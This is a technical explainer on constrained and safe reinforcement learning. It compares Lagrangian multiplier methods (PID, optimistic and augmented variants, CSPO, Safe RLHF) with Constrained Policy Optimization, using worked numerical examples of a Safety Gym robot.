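# Safe reinforcement learning with constraints measured on earlier policies, compared with Lagrangian methods

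## Constrained reinforcement learning and the role of earlier policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some kind of harm, such as collisions or damage to equipment, within a limit. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces to work by Eitan Altman in 1999.

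A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training produces a sequence of policies, called iterates, π_0, π_1 and so on, and each update turns π_k into π_{k+1}. The limit on harm applies to π_{k+1}, but the algorithm has to choose π_{k+1} before anyone has run it, using only measurements of π_k and earlier policies. Safe reinforcement learning methods differ largely in what information they use from those earlier policies and in how much they can guarantee about the next one. Lagrangian methods, which penalize harm with an adjustable weight and correct that weight after each measurement, are the usual standard of comparison.

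### A robot with a cost limit of 25

A simulated robot task from Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the definitions. A robot drives across a flat area to a marked goal, and a new goal appears whenever it arrives. The robot can drive through hazards, marked by circles on the floor, but every time step inside one adds 1 to its cost. The version of the task in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has eight hazards in random positions. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, so the robot may spend 2.5% of its time in hazards on average. Safety Gym lets the experimenter choose this limit.

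The return J(π) is the expected discounted total of reward under policy π. The cost return J_C(π) is the same total for cost. Discounting multiplies whatever happens at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. A CMDP with one cost is then the problem

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the largest cost return allowed. A policy is feasible if it meets the limit, and its slack is d − J_C(π). Benchmarks usually add up cost over an episode without discounting, while most of the theory discounts it, and the two kinds of limit are not interchangeable. With γ = 0.99, an undiscounted cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps comes to a discounted cost of about 2.5.

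Ray and colleagues argue that if a penalty for hazards is subtracted from the reward, nobody can work out before training which penalty weight will produce a desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the robot will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. With a constraint, designers can instead specify the safety requirement directly as a limit.

Linear programming gives an exact solution to a small CMDP with known dynamics. The robot has continuous states and physics that the algorithm does not know, so the algorithm has to learn from samples.

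### What a feasible policy may still do

The constraint limits the expected cost, which is an average over episodes. Suppose one robot spends 25 steps in hazards in every episode, while another spends none in three episodes out of four and 100 in the fourth. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both are feasible under a limit of 25. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that expected cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, and they propose a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row. Even an optimal policy for a CMDP can behave unevenly, because it may have to randomise, for example by taking a shortcut through hazards just often enough to use up the limit.

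Another kind of constraint limits the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) write it as P(total cost > η) ≤ ε in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*. With η = 25, the steady robot always passes, and the erratic one passes only if ε is at least 0.25. With η = 0, the constraint limits the chance of any violation, and the erratic robot looks better because the steady one enters a hazard in every episode. A limit of 25 on expected cost implies little about either probability. By Markov's inequality, it caps the chance of 100 or more unsafe steps at one in four, but it gives no useful cap on the chance of at least one.

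A designer who cares about a single catastrophic failure can still use a CMDP. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a cost of 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. If the failure can happen only once, J_C is essentially its discounted probability, so the limit has to be a small fraction. Requirements that must hold at every step, such as a maximum motor torque, are even stricter, and engineers often enforce them with a separate filter on the robot's actions.

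Training can end with a feasible policy even after many constraint violations, which are harmless in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a real robot. Ray and colleagues therefore report both the cost of the final policy and the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the total number of steps. For the robot, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit. As they acknowledge, this average can also hide swings, since a run that alternates between policies costing 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25. Anytime safety is the stronger property that every iterate is feasible, so training can stop at any point with a safe policy. It requires a feasible π_0 and still constrains only the expected cost.

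### The cost of a policy that nobody has run

Suppose π_k has a cost of 20 against a limit of 25, a slack of 5, and a candidate policy would drive the robot more directly toward the goal. Running the candidate would show whether its cost stays below 25, but if it doesn't, the robot will already have done the damage. An update also searches over a continuum of candidates, so it cannot run them all. The algorithm can instead estimate a candidate's cost from data gathered under π_k, which is called off-policy evaluation. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) write that the exact constrained update is hard to carry out because off-policy evaluation is difficult.

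A result from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, pins down what is missing. Let V_k(s) be the expected discounted cost of following π_k from state s, and let Q_k(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a first and following π_k afterwards. The cost advantage A_k(s, a) = Q_k(s, a) − V_k(s) measures how much costlier the action is than the policy's average action in that state. Let ρ_k(s) be the discounted share of time that π_k spends in s. The performance difference lemma is then

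J_C(π_{k+1}) − J_C(π_k) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_k(s, a)], with s drawn from ρ_{k+1} and a drawn from π_{k+1}.

It holds exactly for any two policies, and for reward as well as cost. The proof uses the quantity c_t + γV_k(s_{t+1}) − V_k(s_t) at each step of a run of π_{k+1}, where c_t is the cost of that step. Given the state and action, the average of this quantity is A_k(s_t, a_t). When the quantities are summed with weights γ^t, the V_k terms cancel in pairs, leaving the total discounted cost minus V_k(s_0). The total discounted cost averages J_C(π_{k+1}), and V_k(s_0) averages J_C(π_k).

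The algorithm can compute or estimate almost every term on the right-hand side. It can estimate A_k from episodes already run with π_k, and it can compute the candidate's action probabilities for any state. The difficult term is ρ_{k+1}, the states that the candidate would visit, because these depend on the physics of the environment. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) still cites unknown future state distributions as a reason direct optimisation is intractable.

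The standard way out is to use the states that π_k visited:

surrogate cost = J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_k(s, a)], with s drawn from ρ_k and a drawn from π_{k+1}.

A surrogate is an approximation of the next policy's return or cost, computed from an earlier policy's data. This surrogate accounts for changes in the actions the policy chooses but ignores the resulting changes in the states it visits. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that the surrogate for return has the same value and gradient as the true return at the earlier policy, π_k, so a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the true return. They add that this doesn't determine how small the step must be.

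A hypothetical fork in the robot's path shows the error. The robot turns right with probability p, and if it does, it cuts through the hazards with probability q, at a cost of 100. Its expected cost is therefore 100pq. Under π_k both probabilities are 0.1, so the expected cost is 1. The surrogate for a new policy adds the effects of the changes in p and q, but it weights the effect of the change in q by the old probability of turning right.

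| New value of both p and q | True cost | Surrogate cost | Cost missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 36 | 11 | 25 |

Doubling the step from 0.05 to 0.10 quadruples the error. After the large step in the last row, the surrogate cost is well below the robot's limit of 25, but the true cost is 36.

Kakade and Langford proved a general version of this for mixtures, in which the new policy follows π_k at each step with probability 1 − α and some other policy with probability α. Until the other policy first acts, the robot's states follow the same distribution as under π_k. The chance that the other policy has acted at least once within t steps is 1 − (1 − α)^t, which leads to an error of order α². A step that looks small may therefore not be small, since at α = 0.01 this chance is already 63% after 100 steps, and the robot's episodes last for 1,000.

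### Trust regions and clipping

To limit the step, an algorithm needs a measure of distance between policies. Total variation divergence is half the sum, over actions, of the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities in a state. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(p‖q), is the average of log(p/q) with actions drawn from p. It is easier to handle in optimisation, but swapping p and q changes its value. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation above by √(KL/2).

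Schulman and colleagues extended the mixture result to arbitrary stochastic policies. They showed that the true return of the new policy is at least its surrogate return minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)² and ε is the largest advantage in absolute value. The bound equals the true return at π_k, so any policy that raises the bound also raises the return, and repeating such updates never makes the policy worse. The same reasoning with the signs reversed gives an upper bound on cost. An algorithm that started from a feasible policy, had exact measurements, and kept this upper bound below d would have anytime safety.

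The penalty coefficient C is 39,600ε at γ = 0.99, so large that an algorithm applying the full penalty would barely change the policy at each update. Schulman and colleagues' method, TRPO, therefore maximises the surrogate subject to a trust region, a fixed bound δ on how far π_{k+1} may be from π_k. It also replaces the largest KL divergence over all states with the average over the states that π_k visited, which they call a heuristic approximation. Achiam and colleagues later derived bounds that use the average divergence, and used them to bound how far one update can exceed a cost limit.

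TRPO measures KL from the old policy to the new one, whereas Achiam and colleagues measure it from the new to the old. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the improvement guarantee holds for either direction, because Pinsker's inequality bounds the same total variation using either KL.

Many later methods build instead on PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a simpler substitute for TRPO. For each action in the data, PPO computes the ratio r of its new probability to its old one. It then maximises the smaller of rA and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where A is the action's estimated reward advantage and ε is here a setting of around 0.2. Once r exceeds 1.2 for an action with positive A, raising it further does not increase the objective.

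Their comparison shows that maximising the surrogate without restraint can produce a policy worse than a random one. It covered seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. Maximising the surrogate without restraint averaged −0.39, which was below zero because of a very poor result on one task. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74.

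Clipping removes the incentive to push the probability ratio outside the clipping interval, but it does not bound the ratio itself. The network shares its parameters across states, so an update that helps in one state can push the ratio in another far outside the interval. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that clipping is neither a hard trust region nor a safety guarantee. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) also states that clipping defines no formal trust region, but says that a separate line of theory gives it improvement guarantees. Implementers often add a further limit on updates. For instance, the algorithm of Belouadah and colleagues clips the cost surrogate as well as the reward surrogate, and stops an update when the measured KL divergence exceeds a threshold.

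### Three ways for an earlier policy to enter a constraint

Most often, π_k is used to build a local model of a constraint whose limit, d, the designer has fixed. The model starts from the cost measured at π_k and takes its slope from g, the gradient of that cost with respect to the network's parameters θ. The constraint becomes J_C(π_k) + g·(θ − θ_k) ≤ d, where θ_k are the parameters of π_k. Belouadah and colleagues bound the error of such a model by (L/2)‖θ − θ_k‖², where L measures how quickly the gradient changes. Each update re-estimates where the boundary lies but leaves d unchanged. Lagrangian methods also measure the cost of π_k, but use it to adjust their multiplier λ, the weight on cost.

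Local models also determine where such methods can converge. A Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point meets the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum: the policy is feasible, λ is not negative, λ is zero if there is slack, and the gradient of J equals λ times the gradient of J_C. In the robot's case, where the limit is fully used, any small change that increases reward also increases cost, and the gain in reward is about λ times the added cost. With a neural network the problem is not convex, so a KKT point may be a mediocre policy even if a much better one exists some distance away. Convergence proofs usually guarantee only an approximate KKT point. The definition that Belouadah and colleagues use counts only violations in the condition linking λ to slack, so it does not by itself rule out a positive λ when there is slack.

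The limit itself can also come from an earlier policy. Ray and colleagues describe a branch of research that treats any fall in return during training as unsafe, which amounts to requiring J(π_{k+1}) ≥ J(π_k). The limit J(π_k) is measured and changes with every update. They reject this definition of safety because it confuses doing the task well with avoiding harm. The robot, for example, can earn a higher return after every update while driving through more and more hazards. The objection applies much less when the protected quantity is itself a safety measure, such as the worst-case return J(π^wc), which is the return that remains when an adversary perturbs the policy's observations as harmfully as a fixed budget allows. A moving limit can also let losses accumulate. If each update may lose one point relative to the previous policy, a hundred updates may lose a hundred points without breaking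 the rule.

An algorithm can also pool data from several earlier policies to reduce the noise in its cost estimate. If the robot's cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30, an average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5, which is more than the slack of a policy with an average cost of 20. Including older episodes would reduce that error at no extra risk to the robot. But the earlier policies visited different states, and reweighting the actions by probability ratios, as TRPO and PPO do, doesn't correct for that difference. Pooling therefore reduces noise but adds bias, which grows with the distance between the policies.

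π_k also defines the trust region, a constraint that contains no information about cost. The trust region keeps the surrogate reliable by keeping π_{k+1} close to the policy that generated the data. It can also conflict with the cost limit. If the limit is 25, π_k has a cost of 40 and the trust region is small, there may be no policy inside the region that meets the limit, and the algorithm then needs another rule for getting back under it.

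## Lagrangian methods and the delay in their multiplier

In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier λ sets how heavily cost is penalized. It rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Most problems with these methods, and most attempts to fix them, concern how slowly λ adjusts.

### Two updates from one function

The Lagrangian of a problem with one cost is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

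For a feasible policy, the minimum of L over all λ is J(π), reached at λ = 0. For an infeasible policy, L decreases without bound as λ grows. Finding the policy that maximises the lowest value of L over λ is therefore equivalent to solving the original constrained problem.

Lagrangian methods reverse the order. For each λ, let D(λ) be the largest value of L over all policies. Finding it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the original reward minus λ times the cost. D(λ) is at least the best feasible return, because an optimal feasible policy has L ≥ J. The algorithm looks for the λ that minimises D. D is convex because it is the maximum of functions that are linear in λ, and its slope at λ is the slack of the policy that maximises L there. The algorithm therefore moves λ down the slope by adding a positive multiple of J_C − d.

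Few implementations maximise L fully before each change of λ. They alternate two short updates instead:

- a policy step that uses data from π_k to improve J − λJ_C
- a multiplier step, λ ← [λ + η(J_C(π_k) − d)]_+

Here η is a step size and [x]_+ is the larger of x and 0. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the baselines Ray and colleagues ran on Safety Gym, uses PPO for the policy step. Many versions divide the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ does not produce oversized steps.

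### Why the price arrives late

Writing out the multiplier step over k updates gives

λ_k = λ_0 + η × [sum over j < k of (J_C(π_j) − d)],

as long as λ never hits zero. Every earlier policy has the same weight in this sum, however old it is. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe λ as a memory of past constraint deficits. The floor at zero limits how much credit the run can build up by staying well under the limit.

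Suppose the robot has two routes. A shortcut through the hazards has a return of 30 and a cost of 35, and a detour has a return of 10 and a cost of 15. The cost limit is 25. With multiplier λ, the penalized return is 30 − 35λ for the shortcut and 10 − 15λ for the detour, so the shortcut is better until λ reaches 1. If λ starts at 0 and η = 0.01, each measurement of the shortcut raises λ by 0.01 × (35 − 25) = 0.1. The detour therefore matches the shortcut only after ten updates, all based on unsafe policies.

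However the run goes, the excess costs must add up to at least 1/η = 100 for λ to rise from 0 to 1. This could take, for example, ten policies at a cost of 35 or a hundred at 26. A larger η or a higher starting λ would reduce the total required, but nobody knows the right λ in advance.

The policy also needs time to respond to a change in λ. Suppose the robot keeps to its old route for five more updates after λ crosses 1, by which time λ is 1.5. The robot then switches to the detour, and λ falls by 0.1 per update, passing 1 and reaching 0.5 before the robot switches back. From then on, the run alternates between ten policies with a cost of 35 and ten with a cost of 15. The average cost over a cycle is exactly 25, as it must be whenever λ returns to an earlier value without touching zero, but half the policies are infeasible.

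Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the same kind of delay in a small problem where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. The multiplier for one region crossed the switching threshold after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, which made the temporary violation larger.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify the multiplier step as integral control, a feedback rule that responds to the accumulated error. Their cost and multiplier curves oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They found that a larger η made the oscillations smaller and shorter, but raising it far enough also reduced returns, because the multiplier swung between extremes and disrupted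 reward learning. Many convergence proofs, however, require λ to change much more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many unsafe policies before λ takes full effect.

### What the zero duality gap establishes

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of D over all λ and the best feasible return. If the gap were positive, penalizing the cost might not solve the constrained problem. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is zero even though the problem is not convex in the policy. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy satisfies the constraints with strictly positive slack (Slater's condition). The result applies to the set of all stochastic policies, not to the subset that a particular network can represent.

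The proof uses the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Return and cost are both linear in these shares. For any weighted average of two policies' shares, some policy has exactly those shares, so its return and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which makes the duality gap zero under Slater's condition.

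In the two-route example, D(λ) is the larger of 30 − 10λ and 10 + 10λ. Its lowest value is 20, at λ = 1. A policy that uses each route half the time also has a return of 20, at a cost of 25. Without randomisation, the best feasible choice would be the detour, with a return of 10, leaving a gap of 10.

Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. The constant of proportionality grows with the optimal multiplier. The paper adds that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every policy. For example, if the robot should turn either left or right, a bell curve centred between the two mostly sends it straight ahead. Strong duality (a zero duality gap) can also fail in robust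 problems, where the constraint must hold across a set of possible environments.

The convergence result for descending D assumes that each policy step comes within a fixed error of the maximum of L. In a grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, computing the best path exactly at every λ effectively eliminated the gap. With a single policy gradient step per multiplier step, the gap shrank more slowly, and the theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero.

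### Average policies and the last policy

Even with the exact λ, maximising L may not give a safe policy. At λ = 1 in the example, the shortcut, the detour and every mixture of the two have L = 20. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are common. The optimal policy for a constrained problem often has to randomise, and it maximises L at the optimal λ. But maximising L at a fixed λ is an unconstrained problem, so some policy that does not randomise also maximises it.

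Under these conditions, Lagrangian methods can give guarantees only about averages. It follows directly from the multiplier step that the average excess cost after K updates is at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK). If λ stays bounded, this upper bound approaches zero as K grows. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with a policy that maximises L at each λ, the long-run average meets the constraint with probability one and the average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far a single step can be from the requirement. These results don't restrict the policy at any particular update, so a run that stops at update k may end with a policy that takes the shortcut.

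One way to use the average guarantee is to store the policy from every iteration and draw one at random for each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that the policy drawn may violate the constraint badly. Practitioners usually deploy the last policy instead, which the guarantee does not cover.

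Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose giving λ to the policy as an extra input and continuing to update it after deployment. In their example, the agent keeps switching between policies that each fail the requirements, but its time in each region meets them on average. This suits a monitoring task, where the agent can make up later for time missed in a region, but it suits a robot much less if each episode over the limit does damage.

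### Responding to the newest violation

PID control, a standard method in engineering, adds two terms to the accumulated sum. With Δ_k = J_C(π_k) − d and I_k the running sum of these violations, floored at zero, the multiplier of Stooke and colleagues is

λ = [K_I I_k + K_P Δ_k + K_D [J_C(π_k) − J_C(π_{k−1})]_+]_+.

The K_P term responds to the current violation and the K_D term to a rising cost. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary multiplier. In the two-route example, with K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.05, the multiplier is 0.6 after the first measurement of 35 and reaches 1 after five measurements instead of ten. When the cost falls below the limit, the K_P term turns negative, so the multiplier drops before the accumulated sum has returned to zero.

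Stooke and colleagues also give a mechanical explanation. In continuous time, the ordinary updates behave like an oscillator with friction that may be weak, and the K_P term adds friction along the direction in which the cost changes. Their analysis covers a simplified problem with an equality constraint, so the evidence for deep reinforcement learning comes from experiments. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, adding the K_P term reduced most cost oscillations to the noise level for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I up to about 0.1. In another task, the K_D term removed the remaining overshoot.

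The gains still need tuning. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the correct λ grows tenfold, and every gain must grow tenfold too. Stooke and colleagues deal with this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. With this rescaling, learning curves barely changed over a hundredfold range of reward scales.

Optimistic methods derive a similar multiplier from game theory, treating the policy and λ as opposing players. Ding, Wei and colleagues, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, keep a base multiplier and a predicted one. The predicted multiplier is the base plus η times the last violation, assuming the next violation will be similar. The base then moves by η times the actual violation. Since the base already contains η times the sum of past violations, the predicted multiplier, which is the one in use,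 counts the newest violation twice. Away from the floor at zero, this is the PID rule with K_P = K_I = η and no K_D term. The policy also takes a predicted step and a real step, which PID control of λ does not include.

Ding and colleagues prove that this method's last policy itself approaches an optimal one, with an error that shrinks geometrically. The proof's conditions are demanding: exact values for every state and action, a positive chance of starting in every state, and optimal policies that all visit the states in the same proportions. Lu and colleagues add that the rate depends on constants that can be unbounded. In a small experiment, the optimistic method and PID control both avoided oscillation, but PID control ended with a much lower return.

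The same work offers a slower alternative that adds a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a quadratic term in λ. These additions make the solution unique, which removes the ties. They also introduce a small bias, and the number of updates needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁶. With either method, training against a slightly tighter limit can make the late iterates strictly feasible, but the early ones may still violate the original limit.

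### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on violations. In the method of Lu and colleagues, the resulting price on cost is

[λ + β(J_C(π) − d)]_+,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and π is the policy under training, not the last one measured. The price can thus change during the policy step. With λ = 0 and β = 0.1, it starts at 1 for a policy with a cost of 35 and falls to 0.5 as training brings the cost down to 30.

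The quadratic penalty also makes the even mixture of routes the only maximiser at λ = 1. Every mixture has the same ordinary Lagrangian there, but the penalty is smallest when the cost is exactly 25, which only the even mixture achieves.

Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy is within ε of optimal, and violates the constraint by at most ε, after a number of multiplier updates proportional to 1/ε². Each update must solve the augmented problem more accurately than the one before. For a small problem with a table of action probabilities, the total number of gradient steps across these updates grows as 1/ε⁶, so ten times the accuracy may take a million times as many steps. A similar result holds for policies built on fixed features, if the features represent the required updates almost perfectly. There is no such theorem for neural networks, but their experiments with them found performance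 comparable to PPO-Lagrangian. The guarantee also doesn't cover the policies used during training.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) combine a quadratic penalty with PPO for robot control in *PPO-EAL*. They show that if λ is already near its correct value, a finite β is enough to make feasible stationary points of the augmented objective KKT points of the original problem. However, their convergence theorem assumes that the long-run dynamics contain only feasible stationary points, which rules out the persistent cycles that are the problem with Lagrangian methods.

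The implementation is also weaker than the theory because the policy update leaves out the existing violation, J_C(π_k) − d. It squares only the clipped cost surrogate, which estimates how the cost will change from π_k. As written, the penalty discourages further increases in cost more than it corrects an existing excess. An optional momentum term adds a multiple of the latest change in cost to λ at each update. These changes add up to the total change in cost, so the term is equivalent to the K_P term of PID control, apart from the floor at zero.

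In four simulated robot tasks, plain PPO-Lagrangian also met the safety limits by Ding and colleagues' standard. PPO-EAL with momentum differed from it most clearly in reward. On a reaching task with a robot arm, PPO-EAL with momentum earned about 33.7 and PPO-Lagrangian 18.7, but on a walking task their scores were nearly equal, at 27.6 and 27.1. Raising β far above its default caused violations, which the developers attribute partly to amplified noise in the gradient.

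### CSPO and the slope of the constraint

A fixed β also can't account for how steeply the cost changes with the network's parameters, so the same violation may need very different corrections. A strong push can overshoot where the cost is steep, while a weak one achieves little where it is nearly flat. CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, adjusts for this using the gradient of the constraint at π_k.

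Let g(θ) be the surrogate cost minus the limit, so that g(θ_k) = J_C(π_k) − d, and let ∇g be its gradient at θ_k. The shortest parameter change that brings the linear model of g to zero is

Δθ = −g(θ_k)∇g / ‖∇g‖².

The step goes straight down the cost gradient and has length g(θ_k)/‖∇g‖. Sampling noise makes a full step risky, so CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the violation. It does this by adding the penalty (α/2)w_k[g(θ)]_+² to the loss, where w_k = 1/‖∇g‖², with a small constant added to the denominator for numerical stability. It computes w_k once from π_k and holds it fixed during the policy update.

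The loss is then −R(θ) + λg(θ) + (α/2)w_k[g(θ)]_+², where R is the reward surrogate. Differentiating it gives

−∇R(θ) + (λ + αw_k[g(θ)]_+)∇g(θ).

The expression in brackets is the effective multiplier. Setting α = 0 recovers PPO-Lagrangian, and setting w_k = 1 gives an ordinary quadratic penalty.

With a violation of 10 and α = 0.3, the correction adds 3 to the weight on the cost if the cost gradient has length 1, but only 0.03 if it has length 10. To first order, the extra term lowers the cost at a rate equal to this added weight times the squared length of the gradient, which is 3 in both cases. An unscaled penalty would lower the cost a hundred times as fast with the longer gradient. The correction also uses the newest measurement immediately. CSPO updates λ only after the policy step, so without the correction that measurement would not affect the weight until the following update.

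Belouadah and colleagues prove three properties. First, the penalty leaves the KKT points unchanged, because its value and gradient are both zero at every feasible policy. Second, with λ and w_k fixed, the policy steps approach a stationary point of the loss, and the smallest squared gradient found in T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Third, if the violation exceeds roughly δ/α, where δ is the product of bounds on the reward and cost gradients, a small enough step reduces it. Below that threshold, the reward gradient may outweigh the penalty gradient, so a decrease is not guaranteed. All three properties concern the surrogate, so they do not guarantee that the next policy will be feasible.

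In the experiments, CSPO achieved higher reward than PPO-Lagrangian on most tasks while keeping to the limit. Recovery was slower on steep parts of the constraint, as the scaling would suggest. On a simulated humanoid, it took an average of 6.2 training epochs on steep parts and 2.3 on flat parts. The best α was 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. The developers also warn that the cost gradient can be noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly. The whole correction depends on this gradient, and a robot that seldom enters a hazard provides little data for estimating it.

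### Lagrangian updates for language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied the same multiplier method to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model against one reward fitted to people's comparisons of responses. Safe RLHF collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, fits a reward model to the first and a cost model to the second, and adjusts λ using a moving average of recent costs. Three rounds of this training made a seven-billion-parameter model more helpful and less harmful in human evaluations. The constraint still applies to the average cost, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) later removed the alternating updates to λ and the policy. Because RLHF penalises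 distance from a reference model, the best policy at each λ is unique and has an explicit formula. The method uses that formula to compute λ from the reference model's responses before training starts. This removes the delay in λ, but the accuracy of λ depends on those samples and on the fitted reward and cost models.

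## Constrained Policy Optimization: a cost limit linearised at the current policy

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, includes the cost limit d as a constraint in each update. A Lagrangian method instead lets π_{k+1} exceed the limit and then increases the penalty on cost. CPO uses data from π_k to build a local model of return and cost, then takes the step that most improves the modelled return while keeping the modelled cost below d. Calculating this step produces a multiplier, which CPO uses only for that update.

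### A bound on the cost of the next policy

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far the true cost of the next policy can lie above its surrogate cost:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ surrogate cost + 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² × E[TV(s)], with s drawn from ρ_k.

TV(s) is the total variation divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in state s. ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the cost advantage averaged over π_{k+1}'s actions in that state.

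The surrogate differs from the true cost only in weighting states by ρ_k, the distribution of states that π_k visited, instead of ρ_{k+1}. The gap between the surrogate and the true cost is therefore at most ε_C/(1 − γ) times the sum of the absolute differences between ρ_{k+1} and ρ_k. That sum is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average TV. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a single different action can put the robot on another path for the rest of the episode.

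The same argument gives a lower bound on return, with the correction subtracted. The argument uses an average divergence, which an algorithm can estimate from samples, so it provided a worst-case guarantee for TRPO's trust region, which had been a heuristic until then.

By Pinsker's inequality, √(KL/2) can replace the average TV, where KL here is the average divergence. An update that enforced the full correction would hardly change the policy, as with TRPO's bound. At γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1, the correction is about 14,000 × √KL. A slack of 5 for the Safety Gym robot is about 0.5 after discounting, so even a candidate with the same surrogate cost as π_k could have an average KL of at most about 10⁻⁹.

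CPO therefore drops the correction and adds a trust region, with δ = 0.01 in the original experiments:

maximise the surrogate return

subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_k(s, a)] ≤ d and average KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ.

### One step, one multiplier

This problem is still too expensive to solve directly for a neural network. Since δ is small, CPO replaces both surrogates with linear functions of the parameter change x = θ − θ_k. It replaces the KL divergence with a quadratic function, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at π_k. The problem becomes

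maximise g_R·x subject to c + g_C·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g_R and g_C are the gradients of the surrogate return and cost, and c = J_C(π_k) − d is the amount by which the current policy's cost exceeds the limit, which is negative if the cost is below the limit. The Fisher information matrix H holds the second derivatives of the KL divergence and measures how strongly each parameter change alters the action probabilities.

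The dual of this problem has only one unknown per constraint, however many parameters the network has: λ for the cost limit and κ for the trust region. The step is

x = (1/κ)H⁻¹(g_R − λg_C).

With a single cost limit, a formula gives both unknowns. Let q = g_RᵀH⁻¹g_R, r = g_RᵀH⁻¹g_C and s = g_CᵀH⁻¹g_C. If both constraints bind, then

κ = √[(q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)] and λ = (r + κc)/s.

If the ordinary TRPO step already meets the linearised limit, λ is zero and CPO takes that step. H has as many rows as the network has parameters, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g_R and H⁻¹g_C with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver, rather than inverting H.

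A made-up problem with two parameters shows how the multiplier behaves. Let H be the identity matrix and the trust region a circle of radius 1. The gradients are g_R = (3, 4) and g_C = (10, 0), so only the first parameter affects cost. The cost limit is 25.

| Cost of π_k | Step x | λ | Predicted cost | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 21 | +5.00 |
| 20 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.07 | 25 | +4.96 |
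| 25 | (0, 1) | 0.30 | 25 | +4.00 |
| 30 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.53 | 25 | +1.96 |
| 37 | (−1, 0) | none | 27 | −3.00 |

CPO's multiplier becomes positive while π_k's cost is still below the limit, and CPO can set it from a single measurement. A stored multiplier with η = 0.01 would rise by only 0.05 after a measured cost of 30, whatever the gradients were, and would not change at a cost of exactly 25, the limit. CPO's multiplier also adapts to a change in reward scale at the next update, without retuning any gains.

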